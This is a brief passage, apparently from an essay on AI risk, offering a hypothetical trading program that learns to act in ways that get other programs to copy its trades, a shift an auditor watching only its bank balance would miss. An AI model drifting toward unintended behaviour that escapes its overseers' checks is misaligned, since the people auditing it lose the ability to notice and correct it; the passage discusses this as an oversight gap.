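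It is stronger for a system that learns mainly from other data. Suppose a trading program was trained only on prices and orders, and has no concept of wealth or ownership. It might learn that it can produce a wider range of prices when other programs copy its trades, and start to behave in ways that attract copying. An auditor who checked only the program's bank balance would not notice this change in behavior.
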